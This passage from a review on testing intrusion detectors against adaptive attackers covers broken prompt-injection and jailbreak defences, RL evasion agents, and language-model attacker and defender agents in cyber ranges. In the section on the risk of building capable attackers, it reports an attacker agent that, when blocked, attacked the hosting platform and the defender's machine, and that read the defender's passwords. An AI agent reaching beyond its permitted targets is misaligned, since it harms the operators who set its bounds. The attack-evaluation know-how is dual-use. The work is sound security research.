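Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined 13 published defences, nearly all for image classifiers, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). The developers had tried to test their defences against adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues got around all 13. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 defences meant to protect language models against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules). Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers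 had reported attack success rates near zero.

Neither team tested a network intrusion detector. Traffic is harder to alter than an image or a prompt, so these failure rates don't carry over. The reason for the failures probably does. The developers had mostly tested their defences with attacks designed for something else, or had given up on a tailored attack too early. A better test has five steps:

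1. State what the attacker wants, knows and can change. The thief in the running example might want 9 gigabytes by morning, control one laptop, and notice blocked connections but not alerts.
2. Let the attacker know the defence, including its code, features and training data. Only random numbers that the defence draws during use should stay secret. A second test with a less informed attacker can show how much protection secrecy adds.
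3. Optimise the attack against the whole system. If a filter with score s₁ and threshold τ₁ stands in front of a classifier with score s₂ and threshold τ₂, the attacker must look for a variant with s₁ < τ₁ and s₂ < τ₂ together. Catching an attack that was built to fool only the classifier is weak evidence for the filter.
4. Vary the effort. If each variant has an independent 4% chance of getting through, an attacker who tries 50 has an 87% chance that at least one does. The tester should also remove all limits once. An attacker who may turn an attack into an exact copy of harmless traffic has to succeed, and if the search still fails, the search is broken.
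5. Report false positives at the same alarm threshold, and the cost to both sides. In the invented example, a lower threshold did not stop the thief but made the theft much slower. A plain success rate would hide that benefit.

### Three recent claims

Olukola and Rahimi's proposed system, AMDS, gives each record a suspicion score, which is a weighted sum of how uncertain the combined prediction of its six classifiers is, how much they disagree, and how far the record lies from average harmless traffic. The abstract reports 94.4% accuracy and a 4.2% attack success rate against attackers who know the whole system. The table compares AMDS with an ordinary majority vote of the same six classifiers.

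| Attack | Accuracy, ordinary vote | Accuracy, AMDS | Flagged by suspicion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 95.1% | 94.6% | 2.4% |
| PGD | 95.5% | 93.4% | 1.8% |
| Adaptive, random search | 97.9% | 96.1% | 5.0% |
| Adaptive, estimated gradients | 95.8% | 94.4% | 3.1% |

The ordinary vote was more accurate than AMDS in every row, so AMDS's added components can't explain why the adaptive attacks failed. The reported success rates of the two adaptive attacks, 2.1% and 4.2%, equal the ordinary vote's error rates. AMDS made errors on 3.9% and 5.6% of the records.

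Neither adaptive attack lowered the suspicion score. Olukola and Rahimi suggest that an attacker may be unable to reduce all three signals and still fool the classifiers. More likely, the search was too weak, since one version moved in random directions and the other started from FGSM records that rarely fooled even the ordinary vote. Olukola and Rahimi do not report attack success at increasing levels of effort, which would help settle the question, and they concede that testing two variants gives no guarantee.

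The threshold for the suspicion score was meant to flag 10% of harmless records. There may be fewer false alerts in practice, because a fast first stage passes about three quarters of records without calculating the score, but 10% is far too high a target for a busy network. AMDS improved accuracy on records with random noise added from 54.5% to 83.8%, but this does not test it against an attacker who adapts. On UNSW-NB15, AMDS had no overall advantage (52.7%, compared with 52.9%).

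Ennaji and colleagues use a realistic threat model for adaptive feature poisoning, in which the attacker has no inside access and relies on indirect signs. They report that the defence preserves detection while confusing attackers who probe silently, prepare attacks on a surrogate model or search for the detector's decision boundary. They also call the defence undetectable, but an adaptive evaluation has to consider attackers who know about it. Such an attacker could repeat probes, compare the answers before and after the defence reacts, or trigger it deliberately to see whether the altered features hide a real attack. The reported effect on surrogate attacks needs a separate explanation, because falsifying the target's reactions should make no difference if the surrogate learned nothing from them.

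Ioannou and colleagues describe their system as an arms race between attacker and detector. They trained attackers with four kinds of reinforcement learning, and all four reduced the F1 of three nearly perfect detectors to zero. The fastest method took about 17 minutes on average and the slowest more than four hours. The system then collects successful evasions, adds them to the training data as malicious examples and retrains the detector. It adopts the new version only if F1 improves and false positives stay within a limit. The best retrained detector had an F1 of 1.0.

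The paper acknowledges that the attackers had generous conditions. They saw the detector's exact score after each change and altered features instead of traffic. They could change each feature by up to 10% of its range in each of ten steps, enough to cross the whole range. A penalty discouraged large changes, but it was at most about 0.06 per step, compared with a bonus of 5 for success. Some of the altered records may therefore have stopped describing an attack.

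The detector's recovery after retraining is less convincing than its earlier collapse. The published algorithm trains the attacker against the old detector, retrains the detector on the attacker's successes and then tests the new detector on fresh records. The design allows further rounds, but the algorithm lists no step in which the attacker trains against the new detector before that test, so a detector that had only learned to recognise one attacker's patterns would also pass.

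False positives are another obstacle. Ioannou and colleagues report that the system's best filter for altered records wrongly flags 4% of harmless traffic, or about 40,000 false alerts per million harmless connections. They estimate that a stricter threshold could reduce this to 1,000. They present their results as a controlled experiment, not as proof that the system is ready for use.

### Live opponents in test environments

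An adaptive evaluation in feature space leaves out the machines, the users and the defender's response. A cyber range can include all of them, but a person or a program has to play the attacker.

*COHORT* (Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues, 2026) used scripted attacks, which are easy to run and repeat, to test fixes proposed by language models. Caldera carried out one of four attacks, such as ransomware or data theft, on a network running real firewall, switch and router software. A team of language-model agents then proposed a fix, wrote the device commands and reviewed them, and Caldera repeated the attack. A fix counted as successful if fewer attack steps worked and two connection checks still passed. By this measure, 46.7% of the fixes succeeded, compared with 10.7% when one agent did all the work. When the researchers kept successful fixes in place and added new ones, the reduction in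 successful attack steps levelled off at 52% by the fourth fix.

Frydman and colleagues exclude adaptive attackers so that, when they replay an identical attack, they can attribute any difference to the fix. As a result, the attacker never looks for a way around the fix. Some of the fixes that failed disabled one program but left equivalent ones available. A fix that passed could have the same gap if the script happened not to use the alternative, and an adaptive attacker could exploit it. No defender was active during the attack, and the score measures whether steps were blocked, not whether anyone would have noticed the intrusion.

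Human red teams look for alternatives when an attack fails, but they are expensive and never repeat an attack exactly. Reinforcement-learning attackers can play millions of rounds in simulators such as CybORG, but they usually choose from a short list of abstract moves. Language-model agents use the same tools as human testers on real machines and choose their own steps, without special training for each network.

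The UK AI Security Institute has used such agents in ranges to measure how far models get through a long attack on a simulated corporate network. The ranges had no active defenders, and agents were not penalised for setting off alerts. The results are therefore useful for tracking models' attack abilities, but they do not test a detector.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) added defenders to its test environments. The attacker used Claude Opus 4.6, and the defender used either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller model that an organisation can run on its own computers. In the two most realistic scenarios, the defender started 30 minutes before the attacker and had administrator passwords, a description of the network and access to its monitoring tools.

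| Scenario | Defender | First detection | Attacker contained | Machines taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | None | – | – | 11 of 13 |
| Company | Opus 4.6 | About 2 hours | No | 6 of 13 |
| Company | alias2-mini | About 20 minutes | No | 11 of 13 |
| Two organisations | None | – | – | All 15, plus one outside the plan |
| Two organisations | Opus 4.6 | 32 minutes | 16 minutes later | 0 of 15 |
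| Two organisations | alias2-mini | Never | No | 0 of 15 |

Detecting the intruder and protecting the network did not always go together. In the company network, alias2-mini noticed the intruder much sooner than Opus 4.6, but it changed no passwords and later locked itself out of its own machine. In the other scenario, it never detected the attack, but strong passwords and existing login limits kept the intruder out. Counting only captured machines would have credited alias2-mini for that result.

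Opus 4.6 made a different mistake in the company network. It replaced the administrators' passwords but left the factory password on the monitoring system, which had recorded the commands containing the new passwords. The attacker read them there and took over the domain. Even so, the attack took about 12 hours instead of four. Replaying a recorded attack could not have exposed this mistake, because the attacker exploited something the defender had just done.

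In a simpler set of networks, the attacker won points by capturing hidden files called flags. On a 30-machine network, the attacker captured 20 of 30 flags when there was no defender and none when defending agents controlled every machine. But the agents had blocked incoming connections, which made every server unreachable. The score did not measure whether services still worked, so this counted as complete success. The connection checks in COHORT are meant to reject such fixes, though one ping and one web request would not reveal that a mail server had stopped working.

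Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also note that their attacker was noisy despite instructions to be stealthy, which probably made detection look easier than it would be against a careful intruder. They ran each combination of scenario and defender only once, so the differences between the two models may partly be due to chance.

### Learning to beat one opponent

A defence that trains repeatedly against one attacker may learn that attacker's habits instead of learning to recognise attacks in general. This partly happened to Wolk and colleagues' response agents. The hypothetical detection rates below show how an average can hide the problem.

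| Detector trained on | Slow uploads | Uploads split between machines | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow uploads | 95% | 30% | 62.5% | 30% |
| Split uploads | 35% | 90% | 62.5% | 35% |
| Both | 80% | 75% | 77.5% | 75% |

A thief who knows the detector will choose the method it handles worst, so the last column matters most. The detector trained on both methods does worse against each than a detector trained on that method alone, but neither method evades it easily. Its 75% is still a poor guide to how it would handle a method missing from training. A tester can estimate that by training on several opponents and holding one back for the test, much as Campos held back whole attack campaigns.

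Alternating training can also cycle through the same attacks without improving the detector overall. The detector learns to catch slow uploads, the attacker switches to split ones, and after the next retraining the detector may no longer catch slow ones. Keeping earlier attackers in the training pool reduces this risk but adds computation to every round. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite simulator research in which defenders trained jointly with attackers withstood sophisticated opponents better, so the approach is promising if the opponents are varied enough.

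A language-model attacker can share weaknesses with the defence it tests. When Opus 4.6 plays both sides, the attacker may overlook the same things as the defender, so the test would miss them. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that ranges with live defenders will stay challenging as models improve, because both sides gain the same abilities. That holds only if defenders have access to models as good as their attackers' and can act on what those models find. A range should therefore also test a weaker defender against a stronger attacker.

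### The risk of building capable attackers

A good automated opponent is also a tool for breaking into networks, though how much it would help a criminal depends on its form. The attackers trained by Ioannou and colleagues produce lists of numbers for particular detectors, and nobody can send those over a network as traffic. A program that disguises real packets, such as NetMasquerade, is much closer to a usable weapon. The agent in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* can carry out whole intrusions, but it combined a commercial model with standard testing tools, so keeping the researchers' own code secret would do little to hinder a determined criminal.

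Such an agent can also attack the laboratory's own systems. When the defenders blocked its way, it began to attack the platform hosting the range and the defender's machine, until the researchers declared both off limits in its instructions. In an early experiment, the two sides shared a computer and the attacker read the defender's instructions, which contained administrator passwords, so the researchers moved the two sides to separate machines. Written limits work only if the model obeys them, so a range for capable attackers also needs a network that the agent cannot leave.

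Researchers can limit misuse by publishing their methods and results but giving working attack programs only to vetted testers. Other groups then can't easily check whether the attack was strong enough, and many evaluations have failed because it wasn't. A shared range could run the attacker for outside developers and return only the scores and logs, although someone would have to pay for the staff and keep the attacker up to date.
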